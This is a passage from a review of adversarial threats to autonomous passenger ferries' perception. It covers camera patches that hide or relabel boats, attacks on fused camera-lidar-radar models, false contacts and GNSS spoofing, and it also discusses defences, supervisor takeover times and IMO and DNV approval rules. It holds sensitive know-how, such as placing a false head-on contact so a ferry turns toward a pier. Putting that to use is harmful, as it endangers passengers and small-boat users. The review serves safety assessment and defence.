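The paper also describes demonstrations at sea, but the figures in the table come from recorded scenes, so they show how the score changes but not how a vessel or an operator would respond. The scenes came from one boat in one stretch of water near Plymouth. The statistical tests rule out chance as the explanation for the differences within this dataset, but they do not show that the method would work as well in a busy harbour. Processing time is unlikely to be a problem on a slow boat, because DFCR took 0.28 seconds per scene instead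 of 0.10, and a vessel at 3 knots moves less than half a metre in 0.28 seconds.

### The kayak that only the camera detects

Every attack in these tests created false contacts, and none hid a real boat. A defence against false contacts can make the software more likely to ignore a real boat, because a small boat that only one sensor detects looks much like a false contact.

If a kayak has no AIS and no radar reflector, the camera detects it but radar and AIS report nothing, so the DFCR score falls. A missing radar echo is much weaker evidence against the presence of a kayak than of a container ship, and the tracker's formula for missed detections gives the size of the difference. This example assumes that a camera contact has a 0.8 probability of being real and that radar never produces an echo where there is no object. The detection rates in the table are only illustrative.

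| Camera contact | Chance that radar would detect it | Probability after a missing echo | Score after subtracting a fixed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Motorboat | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Kayak | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A fixed penalty is far too small for a false container ship and too large for a real kayak. Walter and colleagues recognise this problem and write that their system "effectively disregarded" unconfirmed camera contacts that were large enough and within radar range, which implies that smaller ones should not be penalised. They do not explain how the software estimates size from the camera alone, which also requires an estimate of distance.

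If the software exempts small boats from the check, an attacker can create false kayaks instead of false ships. A ferry operator should probably accept that risk, because false kayaks would mostly cause delays, whereas without the exemption the ferry could run over a real kayak that scored near zero.

If the attacker hides the kayak from the camera, no sensor reports it, so there is no contact to score and no disagreement to find. Neither DFCR nor any other method that only compares the sensors' reports can help. The vessel would need another sensor that can detect kayaks, such as lidar at short range or an infrared camera with its own detector.

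When radar detects a motorboat that an adversarial patch hides from the camera, the radar contact is correct but unconfirmed. DFCR then lowers the contact's score, from 0.75 to 0.45 after one failed check and possibly to zero after three. An attack on the camera can thus lower the system's confidence in the only sensor that is right. An operator would still see the contact on the screen with a low score, but a program that discarded low-scoring contacts would remove the boat entirely.

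The disagreement is still useful, but the software has to respond to it differently. It can treat the unconfirmed object as real for collision avoidance while raising an alarm that one of the sensors may be wrong. Walter and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help detect poisoned models and patches that hide objects, but they tested neither.

### When one sensor misleads a fused model

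In DFCR, each sensor's detector reports its contacts separately, so the software can compare them. Many road-vehicle systems instead use one neural network for all the sensors. In feature-level fusion, the network converts the camera image and the lidar points into features and merges them before detecting objects, so there are no separate camera and lidar detections to compare.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked such networks through the camera alone and left the lidar data correct. They tested six camera-lidar models and one camera-only model on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by cars in traffic. Patches attached to an object reduced its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. In two of the fused models, a patch on the background, such as the road surface, could also hide nearby objects. It cut mAP, the overall measure of detection accuracy,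 from 0.824 to 0.353.

These failures can happen even when the lidar data is correct, although lidar normally contributes more than the camera to these models' accuracy. Cheng and colleagues explain that the corrupted camera features spread through the network and contaminate the merged features, leaving no intact lidar result to fall back on. They conclude that a fused model is as weak as its most vulnerable sensor. However, their own example shows that the design also matters, because the same kind of road patch made one fused model miss nearby objects and had no effect on another.

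In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) reported a result that looks better for fusion. In a driving simulator, patches reduced a camera-only model's average precision for cars from 0.22 to zero. A model with both camera and lidar still scored 0.20 when they attacked only its camera, but zero when they also put a specially shaped object on the car to disturb the lidar. They give no score for the fused model without an attack, so we can't tell how much the camera attack lowered it, but the lidar clearly preserved some detections. Cheng and colleagues tailored their patches to each fused model, which may explain part of the difference.

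Combining cameras with radar is closer to what many vessels use. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fused models on nuScenes, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance, and disturbed one sensor at a time. Strong blur or lens distortion in the front camera's images reduced the two detectors' accuracy by about a quarter. In one of the distance models, the average error rose to about five times its normal value. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points reduced the detectors' accuracy by only about 3 per cent.

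These camera attacks were much simpler than computed patches and required no knowledge of the model. They imitated dirt on the lens, sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, and an extra lens in front of the camera. A computed attack might do more damage. The figure of a quarter may also understate the loss in the direction under attack, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images. Accuracy stopped falling at about the same level for most kinds of blur, so if the measure includes objects seen by the car's other cameras, the model may have missed nearly everything ahead.

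The radar attacks did little harm because these models make little use of radar. According to Zhou and colleagues, the object detectors commonly generate candidate objects from the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match one of them. This filters out false radar points, but if a vehicle is hidden from the camera, it may never become a candidate, and the model then discards its correct radar points too.

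An attacker can also exploit timing. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes *DejaVu*, an attack that delays lidar data by a single frame, so that genuine data no longer match the camera image. This reduced a fused model's detection accuracy by 88.5 per cent. The delay probably matters less for slow vessels. If one frame lasts half a second, a car at 15 metres a second moves 7.5 metres during the delay, while a ferry at 3 knots moves about 0.8 metres. The survey also describes a 2022 attack on lidar alone that succeeded against all eight models its developers tested, including fused ones.

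According to the review *SoK* (2026), attacks on single sensors are well studied, but attacks on the fusion process have received much less attention. *AdvMTO* (2026), which presents an attack on camera and lidar together, again cites camera-only patches as a way to compromise fused models, so later research has not treated that problem as solved.

All these results apply most directly to networks that merge features. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on early fusion, which combines raw data or features. They treated decision-level fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector, as a separate category. Zhou and colleagues tested models that merge features in the middle or near the end of the network. DFCR and the Trondheim ferries use a separate detector for each sensor, so an attack on the camera cannot change what the radar detects.

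Separate detectors do not help, however, if the software accepts a radar contact only when the camera confirms it. The Trondheim tracker avoids this problem because a radar detection can start a track by itself, although repeated camera misses can still delete the track. Xie and colleagues recommend late fusion and consistency checks between sensors as possible defences, but do not test either in their report.

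### Hull patches and disguised boats

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested attacks that hide a real boat from cameras on shore. The cameras protect a port against hostile USVs, so the uncrewed boat is the attacker here rather than the target, but they film boats from much the same angle as a ferry's cameras do.

Reifschneider trained three detectors on 25,262 images, of which only 261 were of USVs. Without a patch, the detectors found 91 to 96 per cent of the USVs in the test images. He then digitally added patches, which were computed patterns in printable colours, to the hulls and varied the scale, angle, glare, spray and other viewing conditions. When calculating the patches' success rate, he excluded images in which a detector missed the boat even without a patch. Few of the maritime tests described so far separated the effect of the attack from the effect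 of the viewing conditions.

| Attacker's knowledge | Boats hidden by the patch | Boats relabelled as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | 18 to 23% | None |
| A related model of a different size | 18 to 29% | None |
| A model with a different architecture | 5 to 8% | None |

These figures are for the mildest viewing conditions. Severe glare and spray raised the share of hidden boats by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea made little difference. As in the earlier studies of ship detectors, the attack was much weaker against an unfamiliar kind of model.

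The percentages are imprecise because each comes from only 33 to 37 images. With about 35 images, a result of 29 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 16 to 45 per cent. The apparent advantage of using a related model rather than the model itself is therefore probably due to chance.

In 420 attempts, no patch made a detector label a hostile boat as a fishing or recreational vessel. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. But the attempts reused the same few dozen images, and if they were equivalent to only 35 independent attempts, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 8 per cent. Reifschneider tested only one method of making patches and acknowledges that another might succeed.

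Reifschneider assumes that the port also has a presence check, which raises an alarm when radar tracks a boat and the camera detects nothing there. A boat hidden by a patch would trigger this alarm, but a relabelled boat would not, because the camera still detects it. The check treats the disagreement as a reason to pay attention to the radar contact, which is safer than treating it as a reason to doubt the contact. The check is weak for boats that radar cannot detect, so it would offer little protection to the kayak.

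A physical disguise gets past the presence check without an attack on the neural network. If a hostile boat looks like a fishing boat, the camera system classifies it as one, radar detects a boat in the same place, and the two sensors agree. Reifschneider cites attacks in the Red Sea in which Houthi forces used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies aboard. He did not test a disguised boat in front of a camera, and his later tests assume that the camera has given the boat a harmless label.

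DFCR would have the same difficulty. A disguised boat still returns a radar echo from the right position, so the camera and radar contacts would agree and the boat's score would rise. If the boat also broadcast a false name and its true dimensions over AIS, it could pass all three checks.

### Comparing what a boat looks like with how it moves

Reifschneider's defence compares the vessel type reported by the camera with the boat's motion. A disguise changes how a boat looks, but an attacker in a hurry still has to head for the target. PercepGuard, an earlier defence for road vehicles, also compared an object's class with its motion, but it took both from the camera, so an attack on the camera could falsify both. Radar measures motion independently of the camera.

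Hardly any tracks of real attacks are available for training, so Reifschneider modelled ordinary traffic instead. He used a week of AIS data from the US coast, with 95,849 tracks of harmless vessels, to determine the usual speeds for each type of vessel. One check flags a boat that is unusually fast for its type. The other uses the closing rate, the speed at which the distance to the protected site is shrinking. This is useful because pleasure boats often travel fast past a port but less often head fast towards one particular berth.

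He simulated attacks by replacing the final part of harmless boats' recorded approaches with a direct run at the site. The closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of these attacks at speeds of 15 to 20 knots, when the camera had supposedly labelled the boat as recreational and the run began within four nautical miles. Speed alone was a poor sign of an attack in this range, because many pleasure boats go that fast.

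Most of this success came from the motion, not the camera's label. When Reifschneider applied the same closing-rate limit to every type of vessel, the check still flagged 90 to 91 per cent of these approaches. Knowing the type added only three to five percentage points. The label seemed to help more with sailing boats, which normally approach slowly, but the nine simulated attacks in that group came from five recorded trips.

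Used together, the two checks raised false alarms in 37 of 757 harmless encounters, or 4.9 per cent. For recreational boats, the figure was 31 of 253, or 12.3 per cent. At that rate, a port with 200 recreational encounters on a summer day could expect about 25 false alarms. Real attacks are extremely rare. If one encounter in 10,000 were hostile, the checks would raise about 490 false alarms for each attack. Reifschneider therefore recommends using them to decide which boats an operator should look at first, not whom to stop.

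The simulation leaves out several difficulties. It used AIS tracks in place of radar, so the data contained no radar noise, false echoes, interrupted tracks or small boats without transponders. The tests also assumed that the software always matches a radar track to the right boat in the camera image, which is hard in a crowded harbour. The simulated boats changed speed instantly and then held the new speed, and many attacks shared the same recorded approaches. The next step would be a trial with real boats and synchronised radar and camera data.

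A ferry cannot use the closing rate in the same way, because boats in a canal approach it all day without hostile intent. But comparing an object's class with its motion could help against relabelling. Suppose an attack makes the camera classify a kayak as a buoy while lidar tracks the object. A moored buoy only swings about its anchor, while a kayak at 3 knots covers about 15 metres in ten seconds. If a supposed buoy moves that far, the planner should treat it as a small boat that may change course. The check would fail if the kayak was resting or if only the camera could detect it. It would also need a reliable position for the ferry, since GNSS spoofing can make real buoys appear to drift.

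## Ferries carrying passengers and the consequences of an attack, 2022 to 2026

Autonomous ferries began to carry the public while researchers were testing these defences on recordings. milliAmpere 2 took passengers across a canal in Trondheim in 2022, the Stockholm ferry Estelle entered service in 2023, and Japan certified the 500-passenger Olympia Dream Seto in December 2025. All three detect other boats mainly with radar, combined with lidar or AIS, and all three have sailed with someone aboard who could take over. An attack on the cameras alone would therefore probably do less harm to them than to Plymouth's Bauza, which steered by camera when its satellite link failed. However, Estelle's operator wants to move the supervisor ashore, and a person there may not be able to take control in time to stop a small ferry from hitting a kayak.

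### The ferries and who is aboard

milliAmpere 2's public trial lasted three weeks in September and October 2022. Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry*, count almost 500 trips over a 100-metre crossing and more than 1,500 passengers, or about three per trip. According to Baird Maritime's *MilliAmpere 2*, the ferry has room for 20 people but took no more than 12 at a time during the trial. Safety operators supervised it, and NTNU had also fitted sensors so that someone in a control room ashore could take over.

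Estelle crosses open water between the Stockholm islands of Kungsholmen and Södermalm. According to Baird Maritime's article *Estelle*, the ferry is an electric catamaran, 12.2 metres long and weighing 18 tonnes, that carries up to 25 passengers at 6 knots. Slides by Zeabuz, the NTNU spin-off that supplied its navigation software, list a 700-metre crossing that takes six minutes. Covering that distance at 6 knots would take less than four minutes, so the rest of the time is presumably spent manoeuvring slowly at the quays.

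Radar and lidar track objects around Estelle, while daylight and infrared cameras help the software interpret the scene, according to New Atlas. Ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to the quay over the last few metres. Vision Systems Design's *Norwegian Maritime Company Develops Autonomous Ferry* (2024) also lists AIS. None of these descriptions specifies what happens when the cameras and the radar disagree, which would matter most in an attack.

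A captain was aboard the ferry Estelle on its first trip (Euronews' *Self-driving electric commuter ferry takes to the water on its maiden voyage* (2023)), and the builder's description, Brødrene Aa's *Estelle*, still says a safety operator is always on board. In 2024 the ferry crossed the bay and docked by itself after someone pressed a button 600 kilometres away in Norway (IceNews' *Sweden wraps up remotely operated electric ferry in ‘world’s first’* (2024)). The trial showed that a person ashore could start a crossing, but it is much weaker evidence that the same person could rescue one that was going wrong. The sources consulted do not establish whether Estelle was still running in 2026.

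Bastø VI, a ferry between Moss and Horten on the Oslofjord, has navigators on the bridge, and its new perception software advises them. DNV's *SIMAROS* describes a system that combines camera, radar and AIS data into one picture for the crew. According to DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety*, the partners in a related project, SAFEMATE, developed software that warns of uncharted obstacles and tested it in simulators and aboard the ferry. At the project's launch, a Kongsberg Maritime director said the bridge system would "double as a digital crew member" and recommend a manoeuvre (DNV, 2022). If an attack caused the software to give false advice, a navigator would still have to accept it, and could check it by looking out of the window.

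The Olympia Dream Seto is 65.56 metres long and makes four round trips a day between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. It locates other ships by combining AIS, radar and "other equipment", according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). The transport ministry approved the navigation system on 5 December 2025. In a demonstration five days later, the captain watched a monitor without touching the controls while the ferry avoided ships the organisers had placed in its way and docked without help. The obstacles were ships, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how well the ferry would avoid kayaks.

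Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* calls the sailings that began on 11 December "unmanned", but The Japan News reports that crew were aboard to monitor the trips and respond to emergencies. "Unmanned" probably means that nobody was steering, because the Baird Maritime article also describes communication between the crew and people ashore. By late March 2026, Japan had certified all four ships in the same programme, Meguri 2040, to sail without human pilots under certain conditions (*Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*). Centres ashore monitor the ships by satellite and have supported two at the same time.

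| Ferry | Main means of detecting other vessels | Role of the cameras | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| milliAmpere 2, public trial | Radar and lidar | None in the data used for avoidance | Safety operators |
| Estelle | Radar and lidar | Assist the software | One operator |
| Bastø VI, test system | Cameras, radar and AIS | One of three inputs to the advice | Navigators, who steer |
| Olympia Dream Seto | AIS, radar and other equipment | Not specified | Crew, who monitor |

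None of these ferries is known to rely on cameras alone, although milliAmpere 2 did so in the later trial with a single cooperative boat. For the Olympia Dream Seto, false AIS messages are a more obvious threat than a printed pattern.

### From a false picture to physical harm

The accounts cited here of these ferries describe no adversarial attack on their perception. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because operators need not publish such incidents and an attack can look like an ordinary missed detection. The collision in the Plymouth tests was an experiment with a small boat, and the documented cases of satellite interference mostly involve crewed ships. The consequences for a passenger ferry must therefore be inferred from its sensors, its planner and the water it crosses.

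Suppressing the detection of another vessel can lead to a collision. In milliAmpere 2's public trial, hiding a kayak from the cameras would have had no effect. But radar may also miss a kayak, which would leave only lidar to detect it, and Brekke and colleagues rely on lidar for such craft.

An 18-tonne ferry that hit a kayak and pushed it along would lose less than one per cent of its speed. The paddler might survive the blow at 6 knots, but the kayak could capsize and leave the paddler under the hull or near the thrusters. Hitting a heavier boat would stop the ferry more abruptly and could injure standing passengers. On Bastø VI, suppression would remove a warning without changing the steering. This would be dangerous if navigators had come to rely on the warnings and were keeping a less careful lookout.

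The effect of a false contact depends on how the planner can respond. milliAmpere's early planner kept the ferry on a fixed path and could only change its speed, so a false boat ahead would make it slow down or stop. A later method could steer around other boats. It classifies each encounter as overtaking, head-on or crossing under COLREG, then keeps the ferry out of a zone around the other boat. In a test with a real boat approaching head-on, milliAmpere turned to starboard as the rules require. An attacker who could insert a false head-on contact would know which way the ferry was likely to turn, and could choose a place where turning that way would take it towards a pier or a shallow bank.

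False contacts can also stop a ferry from crossing without causing any damage. If one kept reappearing in front of Estelle for half an hour, the ferry would lose enough time for five crossings. An operator aboard could see that the water was empty and steer by hand. But after several such incidents, the operator might start overriding warnings too quickly, including one about a real canoe in poor light.

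If ships share sensor data, one deceived ship could pass a false contact to every ferry nearby. *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* (2024) describes future ferries in Kiel, Germany, that would receive sensor data from other autonomous ships by radio and so learn about boats hidden behind, say, a container ship. Kiel's test ferry, Wavelab, carried a captain in 2024 because German law did not yet permit autonomous operation.

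An attack that changes how a vessel is classified matters only if the ferry's planning software uses that classification. If the software misclassifies a sailing yacht crossing from port as a motorboat, the ferry holds its course as though the yacht had to give way. The yacht's skipper, seeing a motor-driven ferry, expects it to turn and also holds course.

The mistake may not lead to a collision, because the software is still tracking the yacht and COLREG requires even the vessel with right of way to act once the other vessel cannot avoid a collision alone. A cautious planner would slow down well before then. The milliAmpere method described by Brekke and colleagues covers the encounter rules but not the rule that ranks types of vessel, so changing a label would have little effect on it. But the method could also fail to give a correctly labelled yacht its due priority.

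### Two illustrative timelines

A small ferry and a kayak that approach each other at 3 metres a second will meet after about 17 seconds if they start 50 metres apart, and after about 7 seconds from 20 metres. The calculation is the same for a ferry at 6 knots heading for a stationary kayak. In that case, the ferry needs a stopping distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake and *a* its deceleration. The table assumes a steady deceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement from Estelle, and a real ferry would stop differently with a full load or a following wind.

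| Braking starts after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | Stops 27.5 m short of the kayak |
| 5 s | 35 m | Stops 12.5 m short |
| 9 s | 23 m | Stops half a metre short |
| 12 s | 14 m | Hits the kayak at 1.8 m/s |
| 15 s | 5 m | Hits the kayak at 2.6 m/s |
| No braking | 0 m after 17 s | Hits the kayak at 3 m/s |

The sensors, tracker and operator therefore have about nine seconds in total, although the collision is 17 seconds away. If the software first reports the kayak at 20 metres, the ferry hits it at 1 metre a second even if it brakes immediately. A two-second delay raises the impact speed to 1.8 metres a second. Torghatten, Estelle's operator, claimed at the ferry's launch that the system detects a canoe in less than a second (Digital Journal's *First self-driving urban ferry sets sail in Stockholm*), but that helps only if the canoe is still far enough away.

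A pattern that hides the kayak from 50 metres down to 20 leaves the ferry too little room to stop safely, even if the ferry then detects it. Late detection is still better than none, because the ferry might be able to turn or the paddler might get out of the way. The margin is much larger at milliAmpere 2's usual speed of 3 knots. With a stationary kayak and the same deceleration, that ferry would stop in about six metres.

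If a large ferry travelling at 12 knots slows at only 0.05 metres per second squared, again an assumed figure, it needs about 380 metres and two minutes to stop. That distance is about 17 times the small ferry's in the example. If the ferry detects an obstacle a nautical mile ahead, the crew and software have nearly four minutes before they must brake, but at 400 metres they have three seconds. A turn may avoid the obstacle in less space if the channel is wide enough.

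Different attacks are practical at these distances. At 400 metres, where the large ferry has to act, a wide-angle camera can hardly resolve a two-metre pattern, and the kayak carrying it might be hard to detect even without an attack. False AIS messages and false satellite signals can affect a large ferry from much further away. A pattern that works at 30 metres may matter for a slow canal ferry.

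### What a human supervisor can add

People can easily recognise many of these attacks if they look at the right moment. A boat that a patch or perturbation hides from a neural detector is usually still obvious to a person, and a false AIS ship does not appear on camera. NTNU's Shore Control Lab receives daylight and infrared video, radar and lidar from its ferries, so an operator there can check the images as well as the software's list of contacts.

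The lab's design requires operators to understand at all times what the automation is doing, know enough about the situation to take over immediately, and be able to switch the automation off at any time. Brekke and colleagues use "maximum response time" to mean the time it takes to notice a critical situation, take control and understand the situation well enough to act. A ferry is safe on this measure only if that time is shorter than the time left before the last possible manoeuvre.

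In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people who supervised simulated ferries from shore. Some were trained navigators and others played video games. They watched one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, with or without a decision-support system, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant first responded when the automation handed over control, and later had to notice a problem and take over unprompted.

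Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The 20 and 60 seconds were time limits the researchers set, not measured takeover times. Veitch (2023) published the raw data, from which others can calculate reaction times. Half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, so the study is weak evidence that boredom would remain a minor problem over a whole day.

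A false contact may set off an alarm or stop the ferry, which gives the operator a reason to look. Suppression gives no such prompt, so the operator has to notice the hidden kayak and take over unaided. The experiment's handover and unprompted takeover tasks are hard to compare directly because their order was fixed, so participants had already practised one intervention before they had to notice a problem themselves.

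For larger ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. On average, they estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to get there and understand the situation, and some estimates were as high as 10 minutes. These estimates are from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would avoid. The paper cites other studies that suggest someone already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more.

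| Time before a person has control | Distance covered at 3 m/s | Distance covered at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 60 m | 120 m |
| 60 s | 180 m | 370 m |
| 2.9 min | 520 m | 1,070 m |

In the small-ferry example, all of these times are too long to avoid hitting the kayak if the operator starts to respond when it is 50 metres away. An operator aboard who was already watching the water could react faster, as could one ashore who only had to press a stop button. The large ferry would have ample room to stop for an obstacle a nautical mile ahead if the operator responded within a minute.

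Alarms may also give too little information. In the captains' 37 most stressful cases, the handover from the officer on watch was fully effective in 27, and the bridge alarms in only 18. An officer can say that a yacht has turned unexpectedly and that the radar looks odd, whereas an automatic alarm conveys only what its designers anticipated. After an attack, the alarm's explanation may also be false.

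Supervising more vessels makes all this harder. *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries* describes the commercial pressure to have fewer people supervise several ferries from a remote centre, and identifies replacing the operator aboard safely as a major challenge. In a sea trial reported in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts worked in a scenario that made them responsible for ten ferries, and took control of the original milliAmpere when the system reported an anomaly on one vessel. A captain who divided attention equally among ten ferries would watch each for six seconds a minute, and a collision could develop between two looks at the same screen.

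Automation may well prevent many accidents caused by lapses in concentration. A Nippon Foundation official told The Japan News that people have such lapses, while autonomous navigation performs consistently. But an attacker may find an input that makes the software fail consistently, and the person who is supposed to notice can still have a lapse. The *Marco Polo*'s crew, for example, followed a false position for three hours although they could have corrected it using the radar and a second receiver.

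### When stopping is safe

Stopping is the simplest response when the software or the operator is unsure. According to Popular Science's *The world’s first self-driving ferry is now in service*, Estelle's fallback is to slow down, give other vessels more room, stop if necessary and alert the operator. milliAmpere's supervisory software also has several fallback states for unexpected errors. Stopping a slow ferry in a quiet canal greatly reduces the force of any collision and gives a person time to look.

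A kayak that every sensor misses will not trigger the fallback. Operators could reduce the risk of hitting one by running the ferry slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects small boats. That distance shrinks in fog or low sun, so the ferry should slow down before any boat disappears from view.

A ferry that stops in a shipping lane may be in the path of a ship that cannot stop in time. Suppose a false contact makes a small ferry halt 300 metres ahead of a ship travelling at 12 knots. The ship would reach the ferry in about 49 seconds and, on the earlier assumption, needs 380 metres to stop. If a remote operator takes 20 seconds to gain control, less than 30 seconds remain to move the ferry clear. Continuing across the lane, or turning back before entering it, could have been safer. The fallback therefore needs to depend on where the ferry is and what is approaching,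 but an attacker may be corrupting that information.

A stopped ferry also drifts with wind and current, so software has to use the thrusters to hold its position. If a spoofer makes the ferry's measured position drift at 0.5 metres a second, as in the first stage of the 2013 yacht experiment, the thrusters will carry the ferry 30 metres from where it stopped within a minute. An anchor, which milliAmpere 2 carries, would hold the ferry without satellite data, but anchoring takes time and is unsuitable in some places.

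Lidar can provide an independent position near land. In an eleven-minute test on the original milliAmpere, researchers disconnected the precise satellite position about halfway through. Software then estimated the ferry's movement from successive lidar scans and motion sensors, and recognised the dock when the ferry returned to it. The average error in the second half was 2.3 metres, which is accurate enough for the ferry to hold position well away from a quay. However, a lost signal is easier to handle than a spoofed one because the software does not have to work out which position is false.

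A stopped ferry may still need to reach the shore if a passenger falls ill or a fire breaks out. RISE, the Swedish research institute, coordinates a project with Torghatten on emergencies aboard autonomous ferries and in their control centres. An operator aboard can override a false contact, steer to the quay and help people off, but an operator ashore needs a working data link to steer and someone else to help the passengers.

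## Approval rules and security testing, 2018 to 2026

None of the main international rules for autonomous vessels requires an operator to show that a ferry's perception system can withstand deliberate deception before the ferry carries passengers. IMO's code for autonomous ships contains passages that could justify such a test, but the code is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. Guidelines from the classification society DNV start from a risk assessment, and the classification societies' joint cyber requirements, UR E26 and UR E27, protect computers and networks. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, but that provision does not apply directly to marine equipment. A national authority can still demand an attack test before it approves a ferry.

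| Rule | Legal force | Vessels or equipment covered | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code (2026) | Voluntary | Cargo ships, normally of at least 500 gross tonnage and on international voyages | Risk assessment, approved test plan, full-scale tests and surveys |
| DNV guideline (2018, later updated) and class notations | Applied with the flag state's agreement | Many types, including passenger ferries | Risk assessment, design documents and independent verification |
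| DNV recommended practice on AI | Voluntary | Systems that use AI | Claims about the system, with evidence for each |
| UR E26 and E27 | Binding on new ships through class rules | Passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages | Equipment inventory, network diagrams and tests of security functions |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but indirect for this equipment | Marine equipment under EU law | Depends on later technical standards |

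### The IMO code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, as planned a year earlier, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) says the code entered into force on 1 July, but governments do not have to follow it.

The code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships where practicable, but has not invited them to apply it to passenger ships. The code therefore does not cover the ferries Estelle and Olympia Dream Seto, and a country that licenses such ferries has to use its own rules or borrow from the code.

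Under the code, the navigation system should "maintain adequate situational awareness". It should continuously monitor the information it needs, analyse the situation, predict how it will develop and make the results accessible. The code does not specify how far away the system must detect a kayak or how often it may miss one. The omission is deliberate, because the code sets goals and leaves the technology open. The applicant and the national authority have to agree on what "adequate" means.

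The passages on robustness are just as broad. Systems should work in adverse conditions, "including diverse maritime environments and operational challenges", and software should perform consistently in varied circumstances. An adversarial patch might count as an operational challenge, but an applicant could plausibly claim to meet this requirement by testing only in fog, rain and darkness.

The code recommends security measures against unauthorised access, and ways to detect intruders, physical attacks on the ship and "cyber intrusion or interference". Satellite spoofing probably counts as interference. A printed pattern on another boat is harder to fit into these categories, because the attacker neither touches the ship nor enters its computers.

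### How the code could lead to an attack test

Under the code, tests follow from the risk assessment. The applicant lists hazards, which should include cyber incidents, then chooses measures against them and writes a plan for checking that the measures work. The national authority approves this plan before full-scale testing. If the applicant lists a boat with an adversarial patch as a hazard, the plan should include a test of the protection against it. But an applicant who takes "cyber incident" to mean a network intrusion may never consider patches.

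The test plan should also consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing". Incorrect inputs include a slow drift in the GNSS position and camera detections from which a kayak has disappeared, as well as the frozen image or impossible radar range that engineers might test. An authority could therefore ask for tests of GNSS drift and missing detections without amending the code.

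Under another passage, safety measures should take account of foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. This applies to satellite spoofing, because a false GNSS position can corrupt the chart display, the land filter and the ship's own AIS broadcast. An applicant who counted these as independent safeguards would be ignoring that passage.

A more general argument rests on the code's overall standard, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. An officer keeping a proper lookout would normally notice a kayak with a strange pattern on its side. An autonomous vessel that misses the kayak is less safe in this respect, so its owner should have to show what makes up for the difference. The argument is weaker for GNSS spoofing, which can also mislead conventional crews.

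The code also calls for an additional survey after major software updates that may affect a system's security or stability. Retraining a detector changes its weights, so an adversarial patch that failed before may now work. An authority that required attack tests would have to decide after which updates to repeat them.

To help accident investigators, the code recommends keeping data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the automated decisions. It does not specify whether this includes camera images, which investigators would probably need to recognise an attack. milliAmpere 2 produces 40 images a second. If each took up 300 kilobytes, 30 days of continuous operation would fill about 31 terabytes, which is feasible to store.

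### The timetable for binding rules

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). According to IMO's report, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

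Before then, governments and companies are to report their experience with the voluntary code. The working group ran out of time to design this trial phase in May, so the committee left it to its next session, in December 2026. The draft instructions for that session include a reporting template. If the template included questions about suspected deception and attack test results, the drafters of the mandatory code would have evidence that hardly exists today. The questions would need precise definitions, since UKMTO has already found that ships report satellite interference inconsistently.

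### What classification societies check

DNV GL's *Setting the standards for the future of shipping* presented the company's first guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which DNV's *AROS class notation* dates to 2018. *AROS class notation* explains that IMO's safety regulations had no provisions for such ships, but national regulators could allow them in their own waters. The guideline gave those regulators a procedure to use.

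The procedure builds on IMO's guidance for approving designs that depart from the standard rules. IMO later used the same guidance for the MASS Code. DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) sets out general principles and then the steps for approving new technology. If the flag state agrees, DNV independently checks that the vessel is at least as safe as a conventional one. DNV says it has verified designs for vessels from 7 to 78 metres long, including passenger ferries.

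DNV later added AROS, a family of class notations, which are entries on a ship's class certificate showing which additional rules the ship meets. There are separate AROS notations for navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. They also show whether the system provides remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy, and whether people control it from aboard, from elsewhere or both. A regulator could use these categories to require more security testing when supervision moves ashore. The notations combine the guideline's risk assessment with functional requirements, an approach DNV calls deliberately flexible.

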